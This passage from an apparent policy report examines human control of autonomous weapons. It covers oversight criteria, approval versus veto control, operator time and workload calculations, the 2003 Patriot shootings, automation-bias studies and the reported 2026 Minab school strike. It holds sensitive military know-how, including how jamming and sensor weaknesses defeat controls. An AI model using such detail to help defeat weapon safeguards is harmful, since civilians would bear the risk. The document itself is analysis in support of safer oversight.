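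The work concerns high-risk AI in general, and one of its test cases is the European Union's AI Act, which does not apply to military systems. Its conditions still carry over well enough to weapons, because they describe people more than machines. One condition can also fail while others hold. In the lost-link case, the operator kept their self-control and, as far as anyone knows, their good intentions, but jamming removed their causal power and most of their epistemic access, which more training would not have restored.

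Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, gives a similar list for public administration. A British parliamentary committee had found that having a person present is not enough when a machine makes decisions about citizens, and that a reviewer must be informed and independent. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act in the time available. Permission is easy to overlook in an armed force. A junior operator may have a working refuse button and good reason to press it, but expect trouble for overruling a target that a colonel has approved. Another of Crick's tests is contestability, which means that people affected by a decision can challenge it. This test barely applies to weapons, because the person under attack has no chance to object. The nearest substitute is an inquiry afterwards, which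 depends on the records.

### Nine criteria that a trial or an audit can check

The demands so far rely mostly on adjectives such as "appropriate", "effective" and "meaningful". The table below turns them into nine criteria. The example column gives invented requirements for the radar-hunting munition under veto control, to show what a usable requirement looks like. The figures are not recommendations.

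| Criterion | What to define | Example requirement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrongful engagements stopped | The share of wrong targets reaching the control that it stops before impact | At least 96% |
| Lawful engagements wrongly stopped | The share of right targets that it stops | At most 10% |
| Time needed against time available | The margin left in slow cases as well as typical ones | In 95% of trials, a refusal arrives at least 2 seconds before the dive |
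| Dependence on communications | What the control still does when the link is slow, one-way or dead | No dive starts after 5 seconds without a link |
| Staff needed | Trained people for each weapon in continuous use | One operator for at most two munitions |
| Resistance to interference | What an enemy, or an insider, would have to do to defeat it | No single person can change the limits after sign-off |
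| Evidence left behind | The questions an inquiry could answer from records that survive | What the software reported, what the operator saw, who acted and when |
| Checkability by outsiders | The claims that someone outside the unit and the supplier can verify | An independent tester can repeat the trials and read the raw logs |
| Money | The cost over the whole service life, with training, updates and tests | At most 15% of the munition's lifetime cost |

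The first two criteria have to go together. A control that refuses every target stops all wrongful engagements and is useless, and one that refuses nothing never gets in a commander's way. The numbers also behave in ways that people may not expect. Let *p* be the share of nominated targets that are wrong, *s* the share of those wrong targets that the control stops, and *f* the share of right targets that it stops by mistake. The share of completed attacks that are wrongful is then

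p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

Suppose the software nominates 1,000 targets, 20 of them wrong, and an operator stops 80% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. Four wrong targets are then hit along with 931 right ones, or about one wrongful engagement in 234. The operator has refused 16 wrong targets and 49 lawful ones, so about three out of four refusals were mistakes. Commanders who keep hearing that the operator was wrong may press the operator to refuse less often.

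If the ministry wants no more than one wrongful engagement in 1,000, the operator would have to stop slightly more than 95% of the wrong targets without refusing more of the right ones. The ministry could instead narrow the target description. If only 5 nominations in 1,000 were wrong, the same mediocre operator would let one through, or roughly one wrongful engagement in 950. This nearly meets the limit by changing block 4 or 7 of the grid and leaving block 5 alone. A requirement should therefore set the result for the whole attack as well as the performance of the single control. Otherwise, the ministry may pay for an exceptional operator when it needed a better target description.

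Before a trial, someone has to decide which targets count as wrong. This is simple for a weather radar at a civilian airfield but harder for a radar next to a clinic, because competent lawyers may disagree about proportionality. It seems best to group such cases separately, since mixing them in would make the percentages look more exact than they are.

The time requirement also has to cover bursts of reports and slow operators, because a late veto has no effect. Suppose the munition reports a target 20 seconds before it dives. The link takes 2 seconds to deliver the message, the operator takes 3 to notice it, 7 to study the picture and 2 to decide and press the button, and the veto takes 3 to arrive and take effect. The total is 17 seconds, which leaves 3 to spare. If three munitions report targets at once, the operator spends 12 seconds on each, so the third waits 24 seconds before anyone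 looks at it, and by then it has already dived. A requirement based on average response time would miss this delay. Staffing belongs on the list for the same reason. One post that runs day and night fills 168 hours a week, which is more than four people can cover at 40 hours each, even before leave, illness or training.

Dependence on communications and resistance to interference need separate entries, although they overlap because jamming is interference that disrupts communications. A link can fail without interference, for example because a hill blocks the signal or a battery runs out. An enemy, or someone on the same side, can also defeat a control without disrupting the link, by deceiving the sensors, altering the settings or pressuring the operator.

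The Geneva elements support checkability by outsiders less than any other criterion. They no longer mention traceability or explainability, and Türkiye stated for the record that nothing in them requires anyone to share source code, training data or proprietary technology. A ministry that wants an independent tester to see such things has to secure that right in the contract. Otherwise, the supplier's assurances may be the only evidence it can offer a parliament. Fitting intentions are the only condition from Sterz and colleagues that none of the nine criteria measures directly. An auditor can look for indirect signs, such as whether a unit has ever praised an operator for a refusal.

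### Thresholds first, trade-offs afterwards

Some criteria should be minimum thresholds, and an option that misses one should be rejected, however cheap or fast it is. The remaining criteria can be traded against each other, so a ministry might accept two extra operators in return for better records. The thresholds have to be separated from the other criteria before any weighing begins, because a weighted score can hide a fatal flaw. An option with low cost, few staff and excellent logs could score well even if its refusals took effect too late to stop a strike.

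The law is the reason for several thresholds. Commanders must call off an attack when the facts change, and they may not trade that duty for lower staffing. For the munition under veto control, this suggests thresholds for wrongful engagements stopped, the time margin and behaviour without a link, and probably a minimum standard of evidence. Money and staff can normally be traded off against other criteria.

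The consequences of wrongly stopping a lawful engagement depend on the setting. If the munition spares an enemy radar by mistake, the helicopters can usually wait or take another route. A ship under attack doesn't have those options, so the gun defending it needs a separate numerical threshold for this kind of error. The American concern about restricting legitimate capabilities is strongest here, and a ministry can address it by setting that threshold instead of arguing about terminology.

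IHL sets no acceptable rate of wrongful engagements, so a ministry that picks one is making a judgement about risk to other people's lives. One reference point is the error rate of the pilots or artillery observers who do the same job today. The new system should not be allowed a higher rate, although reliable figures for human error in combat are scarce. The volume of use also matters. One wrongful engagement in 1,000 sounds strict for a munition that a force launches ten times a year, but for small drones making 5,000 attacks a month, it means about five wrongful engagements every month.

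Thresholds are also specific to a setting. UNODA's programme for the 2026 meetings describes a field manual by UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, that presents realistic scenarios on land, at sea and in the air, with a set of IHL questions for each. A ministry could base its operating conditions on scenarios like these and add jamming, bad weather and a market that opens early.

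Once real products appear, it is tempting to loosen a threshold that the favoured option narrowly misses. Recording the thresholds in a dated document, signed before the bids arrive, makes this harder to do quietly, and any change should require written reasons from somebody outside the acquisition programme. If nothing passes, the thresholds may be wrong, but the ministry should not assume so. Perhaps no available control is good enough for that weapon in that place, in which case the ministry can restrict the weapon to an easier mission or do without it.

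### Bringing the value judgements into the open

People who set thresholds have different priorities, so more data won't settle their disagreements. A commander may care most about protecting the helicopters, a lawyer about the airfield, and an engineer about whether the specification is achievable. If they argue only about whether the threshold should be 96% or 90%, they may never state these priorities.

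*Value Elicitation on a Scenario of Autonomous Weapon System Deployment* (Verdiesen and Dignum, 2022) describes a trial of the Value Deliberation Process, a procedure for such disagreements. The process grew out of earlier work on public policy disputes, including water management. The trial used two expert panels and a scenario in which an armed force deploys an autonomous weapon.

1. Participants study the scenario and rate how acceptable they find each option.
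2. They name the values that matter to them in the case, such as safety or accountability.
3. They discuss what they mean by those values and how each option would serve or harm them.
4. They rate the options again.

The second rating is meant to show whether discussing values, rather than defending fixed positions, has changed anyone's mind. The discussion can also be useful if it reveals differences. For instance, two people may both name "accountability" and discover that one means a commander whom a court can try, while the other means a log that an engineer can read. These are different requirements, and what the ministry buys may need to meet both.

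Two panels provide very little evidence. They can show that experts can work through the steps on this subject, and perhaps suggest which values tend to come up, but they can't show what soldiers or the general public would accept, or that requirements written this way lead to safer weapons. With so few people, it is also hard to separate the effect of the discussion from the effect of who took part. For example, a respected officer might shift everyone's second rating by speaking first.

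Still, the procedure requires few resources, and a ministry could run it on its draft thresholds before signing them. Participants would then compare concrete options, such as a munition that aborts its attack when the link fails and one that continues for ten minutes within a smaller area. Collecting their ratings privately would limit the influence of rank. The people who live where the weapon will be used are the hardest group to represent. They bear most of the risk of a wrongful engagement and are almost never in the meeting, so someone, perhaps from a humanitarian organization, should have the task of arguing their case and the right to have a dissent recorded next to the final number.

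## A person who approves or can stop each attack

The most direct way to fill block 5 of the grid is to have a person who either approves each attack or can stop it. On some weapons, a single setting determines which of these the person does. The American Patriot air defence system, which fires missiles at aircraft and at other missiles, has a semi-automatic mode that will not fire until an operator authorizes the engagement, and an automatic mode that fires unless an operator halts it. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years, describes both modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017).

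### What the operator sees, decides and sends

When the munition in the valley selects a transmitter to attack, it sends the operator the position, the type of signal, perhaps a camera picture and a confidence score, and the time of the planned dive. The operator checks this against other information, such as a map of civilian sites or the latest orders, and decides whether this is a target the commander meant to attack. If the operator has to approve each attack, the munition dives only after it receives approval, whereas if the operator can only stop attacks, it dives unless it receives an order to stop.

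| Event | Approval control | Veto control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The operator agrees with the software | Sends consent, and the weapon attacks | Does nothing, and the weapon attacks |
| The operator disagrees | Does nothing or refuses, and there is no attack | Has to send a refusal in time |
| The operator is silent | No attack | Attack |
| The link fails before the answer arrives | No attack | Attack, unless the weapon treats a dead link as a refusal |
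| The answer arrives late | A lost engagement, or an attack on an outdated picture | No effect |

An approval can become outdated before the munition acts on it, and this problem is easy to overlook. If an operator approves an attack on a radar and the munition acts on that approval 40 seconds later, a bus may have stopped beside the radar in the meantime. Each approval should therefore name one target, cover one engagement and expire within seconds. A console that lets an operator approve 30 targets with one click does not provide approval control.

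Under plain veto control, the munition attacks unless it receives a refusal, so it cannot distinguish a dead link from a silent operator. Engineers can separate the two cases by having the console send a short signal every second and making the weapon withhold its attack when the signals stop, a simple form of automatic self-deactivation. This prevents attacks when the link is jammed, but an operator who has fallen asleep at a working console would still let every attack through.

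### How much time the person gets

A drone detected 3 km from a base and flying towards it at 50 metres per second arrives in 60 seconds, but the operator gets only part of that time. In this illustration, the sensors and software take 8 seconds to confirm and classify the drone, and the link takes 2 seconds to deliver the message. The operator needs 4 seconds to notice the message, 15 to interpret the picture and 5 to decide. The decision takes another 2 seconds to reach the gun. The whole process takes 36 seconds, leaving 24 before the drone arrives.

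The gun needs some of the remainder. If its range is 800 metres, roughly that of the Bullfrog, it can start firing 44 seconds after detection, when the drone is 16 seconds away. The time available for human thought is then

(detection distance − weapon range) / speed − machine and link delays,

or 2,200/50 − 12 = 32 seconds. The operator needs 24 of them, so 8 are left over, enough for a second look or one question to a colleague.

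If the drone flies at 100 metres per second, the same formula gives the operator 10 seconds for a check that takes 24. Under approval control, the operator's approval would reach the gun 6 seconds after the drone had hit the base. Under veto control, the gun would open fire while the operator was still studying the picture, and if the drone was friendly, the veto would arrive 14 seconds too late. Switching between the two kinds of control changes who suffers from the shortage of time but doesn't add any time. Detecting the drone at 6 km would add time, as would a better display if it shortened the 15 seconds of interpretation.

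### How many requests one person can handle

These figures assume that the operator is free when the message arrives. If each review takes 40 seconds and a request comes every 60, one operator is busy two thirds of the time, which looks comfortable. Requests rarely come at even intervals, though. If they arrive at random at the same average rate, a standard result from queueing theory puts the average wait before anyone looks at a request at

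*u* / [2(1 − *u*)] × review time,

where *u* is the share of time the operator is busy. For *u* = 2/3, the wait averages 40 seconds. An operator who is idle for a third of the shift would therefore still miss many of the deadlines in the drone example.

If requests double to one every 30 seconds, reviewing them all would take 133% of the operator's time. Each hour, 120 requests arrive, but the operator can review only 90. Under approval control, the other 30 attacks don't happen, so a quarter are lost even if the operator makes no mistakes. Under veto control, those 30 go ahead without review. The operator could also speed up to 30 seconds or less per review, as most people probably would. Adding a second operator to the same queue brings each operator's workload back to two-thirds and cuts the average wait to about 16 seconds.

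Robotics researchers use a formula called fan-out to estimate how many machines one person can run:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

Neglect time is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long a person must then spend on it. If a munition searches for 200 seconds between requests for approval and each request takes 40 seconds to handle, one person can supervise 200/40 + 1 = 6 munitions.

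Six munitions per operator is an upper limit, since it leaves the operator no free time. The formula also assumes that requests arrive one at a time. A swarm that reaches a convoy will send all its requests at once, and five of the six will have to wait. Operators also need time to switch between munitions. If it takes 20 seconds to recall what the next one was doing, and the formula counts this as interaction, the limit drops to about four. More fundamentally, the formula comes from settings where a neglected robot mostly stops being useful, but a munition under veto control attacks if the operator neglects it. A buyer should therefore size the crew for the worst burst of requests the mission could produce.

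### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a US Army Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. The battery's display had shown the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The Patriot crew queried the aircraft's identification system, received no reply and fired, in compliance with their rules of engagement.

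The British inquiry, summarized in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found many contributing faults. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered types from around the world, when they should have matched the known threat from Iraq, and a Tornado beginning its descent met them. The aircraft's identification system had a fault that its crew did not know about, and the battery lacked the codes for a second identification mode. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and the battery's crew had a poor picture of the airspace. The Army had taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had not focused on recognising false alarms.

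The crew had about one minute to decide. The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. Most of the faults were outside block 5, but nearly all of them deprived the people in that block of information or a reason to doubt.

After this, commanders wanted an extra check before any launch, and told batteries to keep their launchers on standby while leaving the system in automatic mode. Hawley writes that radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track, and the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only to prepare, but in automatic mode a ready launcher fires. With no ballistic missile to hit, the interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F-18, and the interceptor destroyed it, killing the pilot. The Army's board recommended a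 reprimand for the director, who could have aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. Under the improvised check, ordering launchers to ready meant approving an attack, and the director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles threatening the areas it defended, and that none of them caused damage. Those nine missiles came amid some 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. The system as a whole wrongly engaged two of these flights, or about one in 20,000. But Hawley (2007) notes in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that American batteries made only 11 engagements, so those two were 18% of the total. When real targets are this rare, an operator who trusts a very accurate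 system can still be wrong in a large share of the cases where the system recommends firing.

Hawley's earlier report traces the crews' automation bias to decisions others had made years earlier. Designers automated functions without working out what would be left for the operators to do. Operational tests showed that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the warnings did not reach the training courses. The system's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991 then encouraged the Army to trust it, and the Army's personnel practices put inexperienced people in key positions. The Defense Science Board recommended more operator oversight and control. The Army changed its procedures and some of its training, but in 2013 the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, still judged the training inadequate for complex engagements.

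### Experiments on following a machine's advice

Two shootings are too few to show how often people fail. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment close to this task, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice presented as coming from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. The experimenters described each adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing.

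Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. They did so more often when the task was harder and when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively. The estimated chance of changing an answer on an AI system's advice was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25% for people with some, and fell to 16% for those with the most. A short introductory course might therefore make operators trust the machine more than they should, though the experiment compared people with different backgrounds and did not train anyone.

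Part of the switching may not be bias, because taking advice is reasonable for someone who cannot do the task. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, the average participant got 2.65 out of five aircraft right, barely better than tossing a coin.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong, the cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group in 9.0%. Counting only the trials with wrong advice, and adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores, the estimates are about 8% for the cadets and 18% for the comparison group. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often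 for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, whereas the comparison group hardly distinguished between them.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which they interpret as distrust of algorithms. That figure is probably misleading. The number of trials is about what one would expect if they counted every easier round with AI advice, including those where the advice matched the participant's first answer. A participant who was right from the start and kept their answer would then count as having rejected the advice.

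The cadets' lower error rate is encouraging, but it does not show how much training helped. The cadets were volunteers at a selective academy, answered three years after the public did, and got 77% correct during practice, against the public's 52%. They were also not under fire, and a session took about 12 minutes, too short for boredom to matter much.

Adding a person may not improve the result. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments, mostly on civilian tasks. On average, people working with AI did slightly worse, by 0.23 standard deviations, than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to outperform the person alone when the person was better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

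In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) update their earlier work, using AI agents to collect experiments with generative AI from 420 papers. On average, people working with AI scored 0.53 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.35 lower than whichever of the two did better alone. They did better when the human and the AI handled different parts of the task. Results varied widely between experiments, and only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons also tested the AI alone.

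This evidence suggests that adding a human check to a weapon can do harm as well as good. An operator who repeats the software's work but is worse at recognising radars may refuse good targets and approve bad ones. But the check can do more than improve average accuracy. An operator with a map of civilian airfields could have saved the weather radar in the valley, even though better signal recognition would not have.

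### Approval in the 2026 Iran war

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 put human approval of attacks under unusual pressure. The Maven targeting software helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). Former officials said the software largely worked as programmed, and that the people behind it may have been unable to keep up. At a Washington hearing in September, critics warned that such targeting may move faster than people can check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

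The pace of strikes alone does not show whether the reviews were hurried, because that also depends on how many people reviewed the targets and when they started. One thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but twenty reviewers working in parallel around the clock could have spent almost half an hour on each, and planners had probably prepared many of the targets before the war.

The worst known error came on the first day, 28 February, when a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) gives a death toll of at least 175, most of them children, while a United Nations mission counted 157. Two US officials told The Intercept that a military investigation had preliminarily found the United States responsible. The Pentagon had not accepted responsibility five months later, according to Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP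 reconstructs a US strike*, and it had still not published its inquiry as of 23 October.

Accounts of the cause rely mostly on unnamed officials and leaks.

- *Old data.* The school had once been part of a military base, and American intelligence maps did not show the change. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* attributes this to a preliminary military assessment, which also found that the site had gone onto an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials blamed human error rather than new technology.
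- *Ignored warnings.* Three sources told CNN that people had ignored repeated warnings to check old intelligence again, for the sake of "expediency", although the targeting platform itself displayed alerts. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays the allegation.
- *The machine's role.* Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed that a person made the final decision, but this was an opinion.

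The first two explanations may both be true, but they call for different remedies. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* points out that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old and new pictures. If outdated information was the problem, an unhurried reviewer with the same file would have approved the strike too. If the problem was time pressure that led people to override the alerts, better data would not have helped much.

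Reports from Gaza are also disputed. Early accounts said that Israeli operators had only seconds to judge targets suggested by a system called Lavender. Kahn and colleagues think this is probably wrong and that Lavender's use instead reflected the confidence levels that human commanders had chosen to accept. If so, commanders made the permissive decision earlier, in block 4.

### Whether supervision becomes a rubber stamp

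The American advocacy group ARI argued in April 2026 that veto control "collapses under realistic operational conditions" because automation bias, short deadlines and machine speed lead supervisors to merely approve the machine's decisions. It wants Congress to require at least 5 seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement, with waivers for commanders and an exemption for time-critical defences. It cites research, including a laboratory study of automated driving, to argue that people need at least about 3 seconds to gain even minimal awareness of a situation and gain little more after about 7.

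Some of Hawley's experience supports this view. He writes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated, and that developers have taken little more than "a warm body at the system's control station" to satisfy the Pentagon's requirement for "positive human control". He is no longer sure what adequate training for this job would be, because people are bad at watching a reliable machine for hours and then intervening within a minute.

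Supporters of human approval reply that its success depends on design and workload. Cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. The Patriot crews trusted the system because their instructors had taught them to, and the Army could train crews differently. People also sometimes reject a system's output when it is correct. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the output under extreme stress.

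The Patriot case fits the second view somewhat better, at least on time. ARI puts the Tornado crew's decision time at under 10 seconds, but the British inquiry put it at about a minute. ARI's 5-second minimum would not have helped a crew that already had much longer but lacked the information to use it. In the drone example, the operator facing the faster drone had 10 seconds, twice ARI's minimum, for a check that took 24 seconds. A fixed minimum may still be worth having to prevent absurdly short deadlines, but the useful figure is the time trained operators need for the particular task.

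Neither side has results from the experiment that would settle the matter, which would test experienced crews at real consoles for whole shifts, with a heavy workload and rare errors. Until then, it seems reasonable to expect rubber-stamping wherever operators have little time, see only the data the software used, and rarely practise disagreeing with it. Good intentions won't make up for these problems, which largely overlap with failures to meet the four conditions of effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues set out.

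### Strengthening the human check

Interface design is a natural place to start because it affects both the time available for a decision and the quality of that decision. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a study for the UN institute UNIDIR, argues that an interface gives operators control only if they can achieve their aims with it and have adequate training. It has to show the state of the weapon as well as its surroundings. The F-18 shooting suggests one feature, a display of the current firing mode that nobody can miss, with a warning when an order would cause a launch. Minab suggests another, showing the age of the intelligence next to the target.

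Displays that explain why the software chose a target are less certain to help. In the 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues, people working with AI outperformed people working alone by a wider margin when the AI gave explanations. But Puscas warns that such displays add complexity, which can compromise control. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that the best designs make people check the output independently. For example, the console could show the raw picture first and the software's label only after the operator has formed a view. This would add a few seconds, so it suits a munition circling over a valley better than a gun defending a base.

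Training should include cases in which the machine is wrong. Hawley criticizes the Army for rote drills that certified crews quickly but did not teach them to solve problems, and the Defense Science Board wanted confusing scenarios with unannounced surprises. This matters more as the software improves. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An operator who has seen 5,000 correct nominations in a row will probably not check the next one carefully.

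Rotation addresses fatigue and boredom. A general at the Army's air defence centre described the Patriot operator's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Shorter turns at the screen should help with the boredom, but just after each handover the new operator knows less about the situation than the old one did. Rotating people between jobs, however, can do harm. Hawley found that Patriot crews did not stay in their positions long enough to become proficient.

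Adding a second reviewer seems the simplest improvement, but how much it helps depends on whether the two reviewers' errors are independent. If each reviewer stops 80% of attacks on wrong targets and 5% of attacks on right ones, and either can refuse, two independent reviewers stop 96% of the wrong attacks and just under 10% of the right ones. That would just meet both of the example requirements for the radar-hunting munition. Now suppose that one wrong target in ten is undetectable because both reviewers use the same outdated map. Two reviewers who each stop 80% of wrong attacks overall would then stop only about 89% together. Giving the second reviewer a different source, such as current satellite images or a register of protected sites, is likely to achieve more than adding a reviewer who sees the same information. It also divides the work, which Vaccaro and colleagues found was associated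 with better results.

### What the person costs

The most visible drawback is the number of staff required. Keeping two reviewers on duty at all times, with a third resting so that they can rotate, takes at least 13 people working 40-hour weeks. These people also need to stay in the job long enough to become good at it, and during that time the armed force can't use them elsewhere and they may miss a promotion.

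Both kinds of control need two-way communication, since the operator has to see the target and the weapon has to receive the operator's decision. Video takes far more bandwidth than a one-word reply, and radio transmissions can give away the position of the weapon or the operator. Approval control also gives an enemy a strong reason to jam the link.

Delay matters least against fixed targets and most against incoming missiles. Hawley criticizes how the Army used automation, but he accepts that a high level of it is necessary against a mass missile attack, when checking each engagement could overwhelm operators. A force can limit the harm from delay by using veto control for such attacks and approval control the rest of the time, provided crews always know which is active.

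Missed chances to engage a target are the hardest drawback to measure, because they leave little trace. After the F-18 shooting, the US Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific authorization, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for such a request, so in Hawley's view the decision effectively took Patriot out of the fight. Patriot units did not fire again during the campaign, and luckily there were no more ballistic missiles to stop.

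## Limits set before launch and software that enforces them

If no operator can answer in time, or the link to the operator is dead, the only controls left are the limits people set before launch and the software that enforces them (blocks 7 and 8 of the grid). Boulanin and colleagues sort the available controls into three groups. Some restrict the weapon itself, for example by limiting which targets it may attack and how long it may search. Others shape the environment, such as by keeping civilians out. The rest work through human supervision, as approval and veto control do.

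Stronger limits in one of the three groups can partly make up for weaker ones in another. A ship's gun that fires faster than its crew can follow needs tighter limits on what it may shoot at and where, and so does a munition that may lose contact with its operator because of enemy jamming. Boulanin and colleagues still expect every foreseeable use to need some combination of the three.

### Limits on the weapon

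Most of the limits below also appear in the December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS.

A limit on target type is a description that software can compare with sensor readings, such as a shape, a heat pattern or a radio signal. It protects people only if the sensors recognise the description reliably and everything in the area that fits it is a lawful target. The limit on the munition in the valley met the first condition but not the second. Descriptions of warships and incoming missiles usually meet both, and armed forces typically use autonomous weapons against targets of this kind, according to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). The second condition is harder to meet for trucks and buildings, and hardest for people, whom the ICRC wants to rule out as targets.

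Wood describes an anti-tank weapon that combines radar, sound and ground vibration. It can distinguish a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer, so its users should keep it away from building sites, or launch it at night, when farmers are at home but tanks may still be operating. Adding a camera and requiring all four sensors to agree would narrow the range of objects the weapon accepts as tanks. If each sensor recognised 90% of tanks and wrongly accepted 20% of bulldozers, and their errors were independent, all four would agree on only 0.16% of bulldozers, but also on only 66% of tanks. The real protection is likely to be weaker, because a bulldozer is large, loud and heavy, and so tends to fool several sensors at once. Wood also points out that a tank on soft ground may barely shake the earth, so a weapon that requires vibration might never attack there, which would give users good reason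 to switch that sensor off.

The staff can also load a list of places that the weapon must never attack, such as schools and hospitals. The list is only as accurate as the maps it is based on. A list based on the outdated maps reportedly used for the Minab strike, for example, would have left out the school.

Many autonomous weapons are fixed in place, but those that move need accurate navigation to stay within an area limit. Jamming or false satellite signals can disturb a flying munition's position reading. If the reading could be wrong by 300 metres, the staff should draw the boundary 300 metres inside the area they have checked. If the checked area is a square of 10 square kilometres, this removes about a third of the search area. The boundary needs a further margin for blast and fragments.

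Time limits matter because the staff's knowledge of a place goes out of date, much faster in some places than in others. A stretch of open sea may stay empty for hours, while a village street can fill in five minutes. Fuel sets a cruder limit by restricting range. As Wood notes, a weapon with a range of five miles will not attack a city fifty miles away. Physical limits like this hold even if the software fails, but nobody can adjust them on the day of the operation.

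A cap on the number of engagements stops a weapon from repeating a mistake many times before somebody notices, though it doesn't make any single mistake less likely. A munition that explodes on its first target has a cap of one. A swarm of 50 drones is harder to cap, because each drone has to track the others' engagements. If jamming may cut the links between them, the staff can divide the cap among the drones before launch, for example by arming only ten of them, with one shot each.

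The number of engagements also affects the legal assessment. The ICRC regards each selection and engagement of a target as a separate attack, which begins when a person activates the weapon. On this view, the user has to judge every possible strike in advance, so a weapon with ten shots needs either ten assessments or limits tight enough that one assessment holds for all ten. Wood replies that "attack" in international law can mean a larger operation rather than each strike.

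All of these limits could change if the weapon were able to alter its own mission settings. Software that adjusts the munition's height in bad weather is probably harmless, but software that widens the search area because it has found nothing is not. The ICRC argues that weapons which keep learning after activation would probably be unlawful by nature, since the user cannot foresee what they will attack. Wood defends unsupervised weapons, but not this type. The GGE draft forbids a system to change mission parameters "significantly" without human intervention, which leaves a lot to the programmer's judgement. A ministry's requirement should therefore list the settings that the software may not change.

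Finally, the staff can plan how the mission ends. A timer can end it even if the link needed for recall has failed. Boulanin and colleagues suggest that the weapon could stop, return to a set area or destroy itself, and that it could do the same if it leaves the permitted area or malfunctions. All of these endings carry some danger. A returning munition brings a live warhead back to its own side, and one that destroys itself in the air scatters debris over whatever is below, so the staff have to choose where that happens as well as when.

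### Control over the surroundings

Limits on the weapon work best where few civilians are present. To keep civilians away at sea and in the air, armed forces declare exclusion zones and warn ships and aircraft by radio. On land, they use barriers, signs and voice warnings.

*Amended Protocol II* (1996), the CCW's agreement on landmines and booby-traps, makes this practice a legal duty for some weapons. If hand-laid anti-personnel mines lack the required self-destruction and self-deactivation features, the force that lays them must generally mark and fence the area, have soldiers monitor it, and clear the mines before leaving. The duty lapses if enemy action drives the force out and makes compliance impossible, so civilians can lose this protection just when the fighting gets worse. Boulanin and colleagues judge that fences and warnings failed to reduce the risk mines posed to civilians. Many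 states banned anti-personnel mines in 1997.

Users of a loitering munition cannot fence off a valley. They can only choose a time and place where they expect few civilians, so they need to know how predictable the place is, how well they can observe it, how much they can control who enters, and whether an enemy can interfere. At midnight, the valley may be fairly predictable, but the staff cannot see all of it or stop a family from driving through. The family remains legally protected even if it ignored the warning or never heard it.

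### How much danger a limit removes

A rough calculation shows how these limits combine. The expected number of wrongful engagements in a mission is

civilian vehicles met per square kilometre per hour × area × time × misidentification rate.

Suppose a munition that searches for military vehicles encounters two civilian vehicles per square kilometre per hour. Over 10 square kilometres and half an hour, it encounters 10 civilian vehicles. If the software misidentifies 1% of them as targets, the expected number of wrongful engagements is 0.1 per mission, or about one in every ten missions. The figures are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that the munition can attack everything it misidentifies.

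| Plan | Civilian vehicles met | Expected wrongful engagements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original plan | 10 | 0.1 |
| Half the time | 5 | 0.05 |
| Half the area and half the time | 2.5 | 0.025 |
| Half the area, leaving out a road that carries 80% of the traffic | 2 | 0.02 |
| Original plan, but with a 3% misidentification rate | 10 | 0.3 |

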